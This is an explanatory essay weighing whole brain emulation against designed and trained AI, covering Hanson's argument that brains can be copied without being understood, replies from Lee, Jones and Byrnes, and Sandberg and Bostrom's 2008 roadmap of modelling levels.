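# Whole brain emulation versus abstract AI: must intelligence be understood before it is built?

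## The two routes and the meanings of "understanding"

Whole brain emulation and abstract AI are two proposed routes to machine intelligence. To make an emulation, engineers would scan a brain and run a detailed copy of it on a computer. To make an abstract AI, researchers would work out what intelligence consists of and write a program accordingly. Since the 1990s, supporters of each route have argued over which will arrive sooner and which is safer. Much of that argument is about how much understanding the builders need before they start and how much they have once the machine runs.

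### Copying, designing and training

An emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is a model of one particular brain. According to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the model must be faithful enough to the scanned original to act much as that brain would have. Bostrom, a philosopher, later outlined the procedure in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014). Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, slice it thinly and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would then trace the neurons and their connections to produce a map called a connectome. Programmers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a very large computer. Bostrom thought this would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

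Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation. They also noted that no one had yet recorded individual spikes from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

In abstract AI, designers specify how the system works from a general account of intelligence, without copying a brain. Tic-tac-toe is a small example. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the game can go 255,168 different ways, yet a player needs only three rules to avoid ever losing. A programmer who types in those rules can explain every move. But writing code by hand does not guarantee this understanding. *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, a taxonomy of possible machine minds, uses the term "transparent AI" only for code that its programmers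 write explicitly and largely understand. It also allows for an opaque kind, in which separate teams write modules in different languages and the creators cannot understand the result.

Brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom calls neuromorphic, falls between copying and designing. Its makers borrow a few principles from the brain, such as learning from reward or processing perception in a hierarchy of stages. They leave out the biological detail and don't reproduce any particular person's brain.

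Trained networks get their inner workings from adjusting many numbers, called weights, using data. Their makers design the training but not the result. Lillicrap and Kording observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training its knowledge is in millions of weights that nobody chose. A trained network is not an emulation even when it imitates a person well. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none, because it has to match the original "for the same underlying reasons".

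### What it is to understand a machine

People who complain that nobody understands the brain may mean different things. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish detail knowledge from functional understanding. Someone with detail knowledge of a piece of cortex can list its parts, trace how they connect and predict how each responds to signals. Someone with functional understanding can explain why the cortex has that layout and how the layout produces what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible for neuroscientists to learn every part and interaction and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence.

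Functional understanding must be compact enough for a person to hold in mind. Sandberg and Bostrom describe understanding as a compressed representation of a system's salient aspects in the mind of the experimenter, and Lillicrap and Kording likewise doubt that anything counts as understanding unless it is compact. As a practical test, they suggest that a useful description of how a trained image recogniser works would let a programmer write an equally good recogniser directly, without any training.

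The neuroscientist David Marr drew a finer distinction in *Vision* (1982), which sets out three levels at which one can explain an information-processing machine. The top level is the computation, meaning what the machine works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The middle level is the procedure and the notation it uses to represent quantities, and the bottom level is the hardware. The levels constrain one another only loosely, so a child with pencil and paper can follow the same procedure as the transistors in a cash register. Marr considered the top level the most important, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

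A brain may not have a top-level description short enough for anyone to grasp. Marr's example of a higher-level explanation was a bottle of gas, which physicists describe by temperature and pressure without following each particle. Lillicrap and Kording discuss the same example and argue that it does not carry over to brains. Gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. Much of what a person knows consists of arbitrary facts about the world (balloons are rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them), so a short description of the finished mind could not reproduce what it does. They do expect to find compact rules for how brains develop and learn. If they are right, functional understanding of a finished mind may be mostly out of reach, however it was built. They offer this as a conjecture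 and allow that brains could turn out to be easier to understand than artificial networks, for instance because brains are more modular.

### A calculator, copied and written

Two builders want software that adds whole numbers as a pocket calculator does. One opens the calculator and copies its circuits gate by gate. The other has never looked inside it and writes an addition program from the rules of arithmetic.

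Suppose the calculator works in binary, where every digit, or bit, is 0 or 1 and the columns stand for ones, twos, fours and so on. The circuit for a single column is a one-bit adder. It takes in one bit from each number and the carry bit from the column to the right, and it puts out a sum bit for this column and a carry bit for the next. The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and the carry bit is 1 when at least two are. Three bits have eight possible combinations, but the outputs depend only on how many inputs are 1, so four rows cover every case.

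| Inputs that are 1 | Carry bit | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 1 |
| two | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

One sentence can replace the whole table: the two outputs, read together as a binary number, give the number of 1s among the inputs. This is the kind of compression Lillicrap and Kording have in mind. To add 3 and 6, the calculator lines up 011 and 110. The ones column has a 1 and a 0, so it gives 1 and carries nothing. The twos column has two 1s, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The fours column has a 0, a 1 and the carried 1, so it also gives 0 and carries 1. The last carry goes in the eights column, and the answer is 1001, or nine.

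The copier does not need to know any of this. Engineers can build a one-bit adder from nine NAND gates, components that output 0 when both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. A calculator that adds 32-bit numbers this way has 288 gates. The copier's file lists the 288 identical gates and the wires between them, and the software stores a 0 or a 1 for each wire and applies the NAND rule repeatedly. If the list is right, the copy adds correctly, even though the file contains nothing about numbers. The copier has to know what a NAND gate does, and that the voltages matter while the colour of the case does not, but does not need to know that the machine adds.

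A programmer starts instead from what the program must compute. Marr derived addition from shopping. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the bill, paying for them in two piles doesn't change it either, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions don't fully define addition, although Marr wrote that they do. An operation called "exclusive or", which adds two binary numbers column by column and discards every carry, also satisfies all four, yet it would give a total of zero for two items with the same price. Adding the rule that a one-penny item moves any total up to the next penny completes the definition. The program then needs only two instructions: adding zero leaves a number unchanged, and adding any larger number means adding the number just below it and then going up by one. This is very slow for large sums, so a sensible programmer would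 switch to working in columns, and could prove that the two methods agree.

So the author knows what the program computes and why the answer is right, even for pairs of numbers that nobody has tried. Such knowledge can fail, as in the example of the tins of soup, because a designer gets whatever the rules permit, which may include something the designer never had in mind.

Which builder is better off depends on the next task. The author can make the calculator subtract, while the copier does not know which of the 288 gates to change. The author does not know what this particular calculator displays when a sum is too big for it, but the copier can find out by running the copy. The copier can also experiment easily, by reading any wire or removing any gate in the copy. Eight trials are enough to map a single adder. But two 32-bit numbers can take about 18 billion billion combinations of values,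 so trials alone will never establish that the whole machine adds. To establish that, someone has to guess that it adds and then look for addition in the wiring.

Someone with a functional understanding of a machine also knows which details matter. In one common adder, the carry comes out of an OR gate, and an engineer can replace that gate with an exclusive-or gate with no effect, because its two inputs are never both 1. A copier has to preserve the OR gate without knowing that either gate would work. In other cases, an odd detail matters a great deal. Most pocket calculators, Marr noted, work in decimal. A common way to do this is to store each decimal digit in four bits, which have sixteen patterns for only ten digits, and to add six whenever a column passes nine, to skip the unused patterns. The copier finds the six but no explanation for it, because the reason lies outside the machine,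 in people's habit of counting in tens.

A third builder could train a network on millions of worked sums until it gave the right answers. This builder knows the goal and the training code, and can read every weight, but does not know what procedure the weights carry out. In Marr's terms, the copier knows the hardware, the author knows the computation and a procedure, and the trainer knows the computation and the hardware but not the procedure. The trainer could at least write down a definition of addition, but has only examples to define what counts as recognising a cat.

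### The quarrel of the 1950s

The calculator is an easy case for the programmer because arithmetic has a complete theory. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, describes how researchers were already divided over whether intelligence has one when the first computers came into use. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon saw the computer as a system for manipulating symbols, and wanted to give it a formal representation of the world to reason with. Frank Rosenblatt wanted to model networks of neurons instead, and built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns. While his colleagues asked what logical structure a system must have to show some property X, Rosenblatt asked what kind of system could evolve X, and thought that in a number of interesting cases this could be answered without knowing the logical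 structure. By 1970 the symbolic researchers had nearly all the money and posts. They then failed to reduce common sense to facts and rules, and the Dreyfuses concluded that it had been wrong to assume that every domain has a theory. The Dreyfuses were not confident about networks either, which they said might "simply be getting a deserved chance to fail", but the most capable AI systems are now trained networks. Nobody in that dispute proposed copying a particular brain, but supporters of emulation share Rosenblatt's view that people can build a system before they have a theory of how it works.

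### Three questions

Three questions apply to any mind that someone copies, designs or trains.

The person who copied the calculator succeeded without first understanding how it worked. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson likened brain emulation to porting software, which a programmer can also do without knowing how the software works. The designers of an abstract AI need that understanding first, since they cannot specify what they have not worked out. How much understanding copying requires depends on what is being copied. A neuron has no one-line rule like a NAND gate's, so someone has to decide which of its properties to record.

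Zanichelli and colleagues count insight into perception, memory and decision-making among the main reasons to build an emulation. An emulation would be a remarkable laboratory, but to gain that understanding, someone would still have to do the experiments and find the pattern, as with the 288 gates.

Some people want that understanding for its own sake. In his preface to *Artificial Intelligence*, the 1988 issue of Daedalus that carried the Dreyfus essay, Stephen Graubard asked how far AI had illuminated the mind, and he kept this question separate from AI's practical results. Others want understanding for safety. Bostrom would like developers to be able to prove theorems about how a system will behave as it grows more intelligent. A person can have either motive without the other, and understanding is not the only possible source of safety. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some of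 those who favour emulation hope that a machine with an architecture like the human brain's would be easier to align with human values. That benefit, if it is real, would come from the resemblance and would not require the builders to understand what they had copied.

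## Hanson's argument that a brain can be copied without being understood

Robin Hanson spent nine years in AI research before he became an economist, and came to think that designing an intelligent machine from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks engineers ever face. He acknowledged that many AI researchers disagreed. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed he was right and asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains before they learned to design minds. Most of the essay is about the economy that would follow, in which copied workers multiply as fast as factories can build computers for them, and wages fall. His argument that brains could be copied at all takes only a few paragraphs.

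### The argument of 1994

Hanson argues that computers get faster whether or not anyone understands the mind, so people may have machines with roughly the power of a human brain well before they can program one to think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists learn to model the brain in small pieces. A piece might be a synapse (the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another), a whole cell or a cluster of cells, as long as it interacts with its surroundings in only a few ways and has a limited range of internal states. For each piece, they need a rule f(s, x) that gives its next state and a rule g(s, x) that gives the signals it sends out, where s is its present state and x is the signals reaching it. They can have both rules for every piece and still not know how the brain is organised on a larger scale.

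Technicians then take a real brain apart, identify every unit, record its state and trace its connections. A computer starts each unit in its recorded state and applies the rules repeatedly, passing each unit's output to its neighbours. Hanson concluded that if the model of each unit is "good enough", the whole will respond to an input with the same sort of output as the original brain, though not identical in every detail.

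Hanson had two reasons for believing that adequate rules exist. First, ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, so a small piece of brain can't depend on everything else at once. He thought it extremely unlikely that non-local effects of quantum gravity play an important role in the brain, as Roger Penrose had proposed. Second, brains stay stable when something disturbs them slightly, so small errors in the rules shouldn't ruin the result. Hanson granted that the rules might still be hard to find, and he didn't say how anyone would know in advance which models were good enough. He expected early attempts to fail on details such as the hormones that regulate emotion, and thought most of these near-uploads would go mad or attempt suicide.

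He also took cheap hardware for granted. In one worked example he assumed that a brain model needs a million billion (10^15) instructions per second, roughly what one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, can do in low-precision arithmetic. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, running at up to about five times human speed. At that price an emulation could not undercut many human workers.

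### Porting, and what the porter has to know

Hanson compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new language or a new kind of computer. Suppose a firm wants to keep its old payroll program when it replaces its computers. A programmer could work out the firm's pay rules from the old program and write a new one that follows them. Or the programmer could translate the old program line by line, without learning why it adds a certain sum to some employees' pay in December. The translation will still add the sum. But Hanson noted that line-by-line translation requires understanding the language in which the program was written.

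In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with Horgan about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson changed the comparison slightly. He said a programmer can write an emulator that makes a new computer look like the old one to the old software. Nobody then has to translate the payroll program, but whoever writes the emulator must still know what the old processor does with every instruction. For brains, Hanson listed three requirements: cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and signal-processing models of every kind of brain cell. He expected all three within roughly a century. When Horgan asked how engineers could emulate something that scientists can't explain, Hanson replied that explaining "isn't all or nothing". The engineers would have to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the arrangement works at higher levels.

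Hanson claimed that copying a brain takes detailed knowledge of its cell types but no functional understanding of the brain. How much effort this saves depends on how hard it is to describe what each cell type does. A processor's designers write a manual that lists its few hundred or few thousand instructions. Neuroscientists have to work out the equivalent manual for neurons by experiment, and they don't know how long that manual will be.

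### Does the brain have a readable language?

The writer Timothy B. Lee objected that engineers can emulate a computer only because other engineers designed it to a specification, which defines the details that matter. In his view, a brain has no specification, so a modeller must guess what to leave out, and small errors will grow until the simulation goes wrong, as they do in long-range weather forecasts.

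In *Signal Mappers Decouple* (January 2011), Hanson agreed that no human designed the brain but replied that evolution had, under heavy pressure to make it process signals. The parts of any signal processor can vary in far more independent ways than it has signals. A wire in a pocket calculator contains an enormous number of atoms, each with its own position and speed, yet it carries a single bit. The calculator works only because its designers stopped the jostling of the atoms from changing that bit. Evolution would have had to do the same for brains, by decoupling the signals from the rest of the chemistry. Weather, by contrast, has no such signals, so nothing in it stops small disturbances from growing.

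If this is right, a modeller needs to find only the variables that carry signals and how each part of the brain turns inputs into outputs. As evidence, Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, none of which simulates the physics of a real ear. He also noted that people still function after a blow to the head, and can do most of what most jobs require while on moderate doses of drugs designed to interfere with neurotransmitters. Since he wanted to know whether emulations could replace workers, he considered the equivalent of a person on mild drugs good enough.

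The drugs are better evidence than the blow because a drug acts on every cell that has the right receptor, just as a modeller who gets one type of cell wrong gets it wrong in the same way throughout the brain. But a drugged brain still has all its own ways of compensating, while an emulation would have only the ones that somebody had noticed and included.

Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, accused Hanson of changing the claim. Lee wrote that researchers would have to understand how the brain works in some detail to identify its key signals and mappings, and porting was supposed to avoid that. The accusation is unfair, because Hanson had asked for models of the local units in 1994 and now repeated that decent models of each cell type were enough. But Lee was right that engineers did not build artificial ears by scanning an ear and porting it. They had known how to turn sound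 into electrical signals for more than a century, and they worked out what an ear has to achieve and achieved it another way. The implants are therefore evidence that signals can be separated from the surrounding biology, but their makers had the functional understanding that Hanson hoped to do without.

Lee also doubted that good knowledge of the parts would be enough to predict the whole, and gave protein folding as an example. Biologists knew the sequences of amino acids and much of the chemistry, but he thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within his readers' lifetimes, because the general problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case in a reasonable time). In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a trained network, predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It learned from known proteins and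 didn't simulate how the atoms move, so Lee was wrong about prediction but not clearly wrong about simulation. The comparison with brains is also weak, because calculating how a protein folds requires searching a vast number of shapes for the best one, whereas an emulation only updates each unit in turn. Doubling the number of units and connections in an emulation roughly doubles the computation.

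The physicist Richard Jones, who reviewed *The Age of Em*, attacked decoupling in a separate post about mind uploading. He argued that a computer chip has a clean digital layer because people designed one, and that there is no reason to expect one in a brain. Thinking constantly and physically remodels neurons and synapses, through molecules that change shape in response to their surroundings, so Jones considered the molecule the basic unit of biological computing. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson called this generic scepticism. He replied that bones, muscles and lungs are made of molecules too, and that engineers have built working replacements for many organs without modelling them at that level. He added that some chips can also rewire themselves while they run.

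The comparison with chips doesn't help Hanson much. A programmable chip changes its wiring by rules that its makers wrote down, whereas the brain's rules for rewiring itself are part of what a modeller has to discover. Hanson partly agreed with Jones in *How Does Brain Code Differ*, where he wrote that evolution never separated hardware from software. Signals could still be largely independent of the rest of the cell's chemistry, but it would be harder to tell by inspection which molecules belong to the signal.

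### Which has the simpler substitute?

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells*, a post from a later wave of excitement about AI, Hanson argued that both routes require people to understand something well enough to build a working substitute for it. Ordinary AI, by which he meant every approach except emulation, requires this understanding of a whole brain. Emulation requires it only for the signaling of brain cells, since a model can leave out how cells reproduce or fight infection. Emulation also requires scans and fast computers, but simpler cells would allow a coarser scan and a smaller computer. Which route is harder therefore depends mainly on whether a brain or a brain cell has the simpler substitute.

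A brain can't be simpler than the cells it contains, but a substitute for it might be. An hourglass, for example, is easier to replace than to copy in software. A copy would have to model thousands of irregular grains rubbing against one another, but a kitchen timer can replace it. Hanson reasoned that for brains to be like hourglasses, they must be far more complicated than intelligence requires, and their cells must be so intricate that a model can leave out very little. There must also be a simple design that people are about to find but that evolution hasn't produced, despite long selection for brains that need fewer resources.

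Hanson thought this unlikely. People do a very wide range of tasks, and even if a simple system could do each one, a system that does them all may have to be complex. He took "intelligence" to mean little more than being better at mental work, and saw no reason to accept Eliezer Yudkowsky's view, argued in their 2008 debate, that it should have a compact theory. In the parts of the brain that engineers had emulated, such as those that first process sights and sounds, the cells' behavior looked quite simple, so he bet that cells would be easier to model than brains.

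In March 2016 Hanson explained in *How Good 99% Brains* why progress in neuroscience had not changed his mind. A part of a software system can be measured by its lines of code, which roughly indicate how much understanding it embodies and how hard it is to write, or by the memory and processing it uses. A photo archive might fill a disk but need only a short program, while the tax rules in an accounting program take thousands of lines and hardly any memory. Hanson argued that brain volume is like memory use, because activity is roughly even across the brain. Researchers will tend to understand the parts with the least code first. The easiest quarter of the brain by volume might then hold 1% or less of its code, and someone who understood 99% of the volume could still be far from building a mind.

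The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has counted the brain's lines of code. The reasoning also applies to Hanson's own evidence. The early stages of sight and hearing are among the best understood parts of the brain. If researchers understand the easy parts first, finding simple cells there is weak evidence that cells elsewhere are simple.

In *sciam blog article*, a message to a mailing list, Rafal Smigrodzki (2016) accepted the argument's premises but rejected its conclusion. Smigrodzki, who had once tried and failed to find genes that wire up part of the brain, agreed that evolution had produced a great deal of intricate code in the brainstem and neighbouring regions. But he thought those regions mostly run the body, and that intelligence comes from the cortex, which is modular and probably runs much the same procedure throughout. He guessed that as little as 9 kilobytes of genetic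 code might separate a human brain from a chimpanzee's. He also thought AI researchers could learn much faster than biologists, since altering a mouse and measuring the effects takes six months to two years, while a programmer may see the first results of a change in five minutes. He expected general AI long before anyone uploaded a mouse.

A reader of Hanson's post made the simpler objection that people needn't write all that code, because they can feed large amounts of data to a learning algorithm and let it adapt. The reader expected this to produce general AI before emulations arrived. Trained networks have since gone far ahead of emulations, without anyone finding the concise theory of intelligence that Hanson doubted. He may therefore have been right that the brain contains a great deal of code but wrong about which machine would come first, because his comparison assumed that people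 get a substitute for a thing by understanding it.

### Byrnes's eight examples

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson claims that a brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, so anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the brain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains work, quotes this claim in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). His objections are about emulating the cells accurately, which he doubts anyone can do without knowing what neurons are for.

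Byrnes imagined the source code that each method would produce. Hanson's would be an immense list of neurons and their connections, recording, for example, the properties of neuron 782384364 and the type of synapse that connects it to neuron 935783951. Reverse-engineering the brain would produce something like an unusually complicated machine-learning program. Its parts would have sensible names such as "value function", and only the person's memories, beliefs and desires would be in unreadable tables of numbers taken from the scan. Both methods need a human connectome first. Byrnes thinks that will be the slow and expensive part, so he wants people to start on it whichever method is right.

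His first example is the release of breast milk. While a mother suckles her young, oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast release milk. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others wanted to know how the cells stay synchronised when no synapses or electrical junctions link them. Finding an explanation took another twenty years. In a 2008 computer model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks describe as a neuron's inputs, and these chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue to neighbouring cells.

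A connectome would show no connections between these cells. Someone who copied the cells from it would probably simulate neurons that fire out of step, and would have no reason to suspect a mistake unless they knew the cells should fire together. Someone who knows what the cells are for can skip the mechanism and write one line of code that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling. Leng's field eventually built a model from the cells up, which is what Hanson says can be done. But the researchers knew exactly which behaviour they wanted to reproduce, and the cells were unusually easy to study.

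In Byrnes's second case, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later avoids that food afterwards. By his account, it won't learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. In 2015, Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in the insula, a part of the cortex. A new taste sets off two chemical changes inside neurons there, which begin 15 to 30 minutes later. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight. Presumably a nausea signal has an effect only if it arrives while these changes last.

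In terms of the rules f and g, these chemical levels belong in the state s. Suppose an experimenter assumes that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the past few seconds. If two neurons of the same type receive identical signals but respond differently because one of the animals tried a new food at breakfast, the difference will look like noise. Hanson's scheme allows slow internal states, so the example doesn't rule out his rules, but it shows how hard they may be to find. A researcher testing for an eight-hour memory can run at most three trials a day on a given cell, and must first think of looking for one. Someone who knows that the insula helps animals avoid poison has a reason to look, because poisons take hours to act. Byrnes suspects that ordinary thinking relies on similar effects, since an idea seems easier to recall if it came up three hours ago than if it last came up yesterday,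 but he could not find the paper he remembered on the subject.

The third example is the synaptic triad, a junction of three neurons in the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. Normally the axon, or output fibre, of one neuron meets a dendrite of another. In a triad, the incoming axon contacts both a relay cell and an inhibitory cell, and a dendrite of the inhibitory cell then acts as an output, sending its own signal to the relay cell. The dendrite can send this signal while the rest of the inhibitory cell is silent, so a model that gives each neuron one output, sent down its axon, will leave it out.

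Byrnes used this to challenge Hanson's bet that cells are simpler than brains. He compared N, the number of different low-level components that a copier must characterise, with M, the number of functional parts that a reverse engineer must understand. If strange components like the triad are common, N may be about as large as M, and copying would save no work. That would contradict the natural assumption that evolution built many different machines from a few standard components, which would make N much smaller than M. Byrnes put M at no more than hundreds or low thousands, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain and the rest of the body.

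One strange junction can't show how large N is, and the limit on genes applies to components as much as to functions. But Hanson's argument about volume gives Byrnes some support. If small regions hold most of the brain's code, they may also hold most of its unusual cells, and an emulator can't leave them until last. The hypothalamus is about the size of an almond, and two of the eight examples come from it: the oxytocin cells and a set of astrocytes (cells that support neurons) in which the activity of certain genes varies with the time of day.

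Most of the remaining examples add to what someone copying a brain may have to measure. Neurons can change their behaviour permanently by switching genes on or off in the nucleus. Many of their receptors set off chains of chemical reactions that can have almost any effect over almost any period. Nobody had fully reproduced the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Byrnes also cited a book's account, which he said he had not checked, of some thirty neurons that drive a lobster's stomach. According to the book, researchers mapped the connections between these neurons long ago but still can't fully explain how they work.

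His most general point is about how the makers of a simulation would know when it is finished. Until it behaves like the real brain, they have only a bad model and no clue how to repair it. Even when its behaviour seems right, they can't tell whether a component is accurate enough unless they know what it is supposed to do. Someone copying the adder's OR gate has the same problem.

### Replies to Byrnes

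One commenter on the post also defended the bottom-up method by appealing to the difficulty of checking a model. A model written from a high-level theory might omit something subtle that the theory doesn't cover, and the commenter couldn't see how anyone would notice. Understanding each piece but not the whole ought to be enough for an emulation. Both methods need some outside test, and the obvious one is to compare the simulated activity, cell by cell, with recordings from a living brain. Someone copying a brain could use that test without any theory of what the cells are for. But neuroscientists still have no such recording of a whole brain.

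Another commenter agreed with Byrnes that modelling every cell was hopeless and proposed skipping it. Researchers would fill a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, then train a network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. The commenter wrote that this did not strictly require neuroscience, although some would help in choosing the network's structure. The method is closer to training than to copying. It has the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary, because a network can match everything the sensors recorded and still differ from the mouse in whatever they did not record.

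A third reader took the failure to upload the worm *C. elegans* to mean that human uploads must wait for superhuman AI. Byrnes thought this conclusion was too hasty, because davidad, a researcher who had worked on uploading the worm, was still hopeful about a crash programme for humans. A commenter thought the main hardware obstacle was how slowly current chips move data in and out of memory. Byrnes replied that people who understood the brain's learning algorithms could rewrite them to suit the chips, whereas someone copying a brain without that knowledge would have to run every neuron as it was found.

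Byrnes would prefer Hanson to be right, because he thinks an upload that nobody understands would be safer than a reverse-engineered one. Its owners could run many fast copies of a kind and clever person and set them to work on making AI safe, while most attempts to alter the program would break it. People would know how to change a reverse-engineered upload. They could give it ten times as many neurons in the cortex, or replace its human drives with a desire to raise a company's share price. Byrnes expects that once this knowledge became public, other people would use it to build brain-like AI within a couple of years.

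One of his readers suspected that an opaque upload would not be so hard to alter. Hanson describes brain code as a large tangled package that is hard to understand and modify, which supports Byrnes on this. But in 1994 Hanson had described how somebody might change an upload's values without understanding them. They could try something crude, such as the equivalent of a drug or even torture, see what it did, and start again from a saved copy as often as they liked.

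## The 2008 roadmap and how much understanding an emulation needs

Hanson's 1994 argument left open how detailed the model of each piece of brain has to be. In May 2007 he joined neuroscientists, microscopists, computer scientists and nanotechnologists in Oxford for a two-day workshop on that and related questions. The roadmap Sandberg and Bostrom wrote afterwards is the fullest technical statement of the copying route. Their central hypothesis is that engineers have "little need for whole-system understanding" but do need a database of the brain's low-level parts and knowledge of the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment.

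### What makes a copy an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation by contrast with simulation. A rule f determines a system's next state from its input I and current state x, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule, g, gives the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). These are much like Hanson's two rules, but for the whole brain instead of one unit. A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the original.

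By this definition, the person who copied the calculator gate by gate made an emulation. The person who wrote an addition program from scratch made only a simulation, because the program gives the same sums but passes through states that match nothing inside the calculator. If someone cuts a wire in the calculator, the copier can reproduce the wrong answers by deleting the same wire from the copy, but the addition program has no corresponding wire to delete.

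Strictly applied, the definition would make it impossible to emulate a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference in their starting state eventually leads to a completely different course, and no model starts in exactly the right state. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, which a model passes if its errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise. The copy will still drift away from the original, but only as the original might have done if the noise had been different. This answers Lee's comparison with weather forecasts more simply than Hanson did, because it allows the errors to grow. An emulation only has to keep behaving as that person might have, and does not have to be right in the way a forecast of next month's weather does. The softer test does not help with a systematic mistake, such as a wrong rule for one type of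 synapse, which would push every copy in the same direction.

The builder also has to choose a level of description. The copied calculator matches the workings of the original only at the level of gates and ignores the atoms in the wires. Sandberg and Bostrom require a brain model to include all the "relevant properties", and they call identifying those properties a crucial issue. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), argues that which properties are relevant depends on what the copy is supposed to reproduce. A belief may be whatever plays the right part in reasoning and action, in which case anything organised in the right way could have it. The experience of seeing green seems less easily defined by the part it plays. So whether a copy has to include the chemistry of neurons may depend on which theory of consciousness is true.

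Sandberg and Bostrom set most of that problem aside by ranking kinds of success. The lowest levels are a parts list, a complete scan and a database that combines the two, none of which counts as an emulation. The third level is a model that shows basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A model at the fourth level behaves and learns as humans generally do. At the fifth, it resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. The owner of a pet emulated at this level should be able to recognise the animal. The highest levels are holding down a job, having conscious experience and being the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom mainly discuss the first five levels, but the economy Hanson predicted depends on emulations that can do a job.

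### Scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom list their assumptions in the roadmap. Their central hypothesis about understanding is one they call non-organicism. They also assume that researchers can understand the brain's component parts well enough to simulate them accurately. A third assumption, scale separation, determines how small those parts have to be.

Two scales are separate when someone can predict what happens at the larger one without following the details of the smaller. For example, a physicist can calculate how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without tracking every atom. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a separation at some scale between atoms and the whole organ. They accept that emulation is infeasible if it does not, since a model at any practical scale would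 leave out something that matters.

They had some reason to worry, because in 2008 Houweling and Brecht showed that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. This counts against models that average over many neurons, but not against models that include every neuron but simplify what happens inside each one. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a gap might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and strengths could replace the detailed chemistry, or between single molecules and their concentrations. They considered a gap above the neuron less likely.

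Hanson later argued for scale separation, on the grounds that evolution must have decoupled the brain's signals from the rest of its chemistry. The roadmap treats scale separation as a question for experiment. Researchers would model the same small piece of brain at several levels of detail and compare the results with the real tissue. If a coarse model does everything relevant that the tissue does, the details it omits do not matter, at least in that piece.

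### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala, one of the participants, proposed an ordered set of levels at which to model a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it and estimated what a human brain would require at each level. Their estimates of computing power are in FLOPS, or arithmetic operations per second, for an emulation that runs as fast as the original brain.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Computing (FLOPS) |
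|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
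| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where the complexes are inside the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | no estimate | no estimate |

Towards the top of the table, a model needs less computing but its builder has to understand more. The builder of a level 1 model would have to know what each module of the mind computes and how, as the designers of an abstract AI do. At the bottom, physicists already understand the basic mechanics, and the builder would need no theory of neurons. A low-level model needs an enormous number of simple facts, such as the type and position of every molecule, while a high-level one needs a small number of very complicated facts about what the person thinks.

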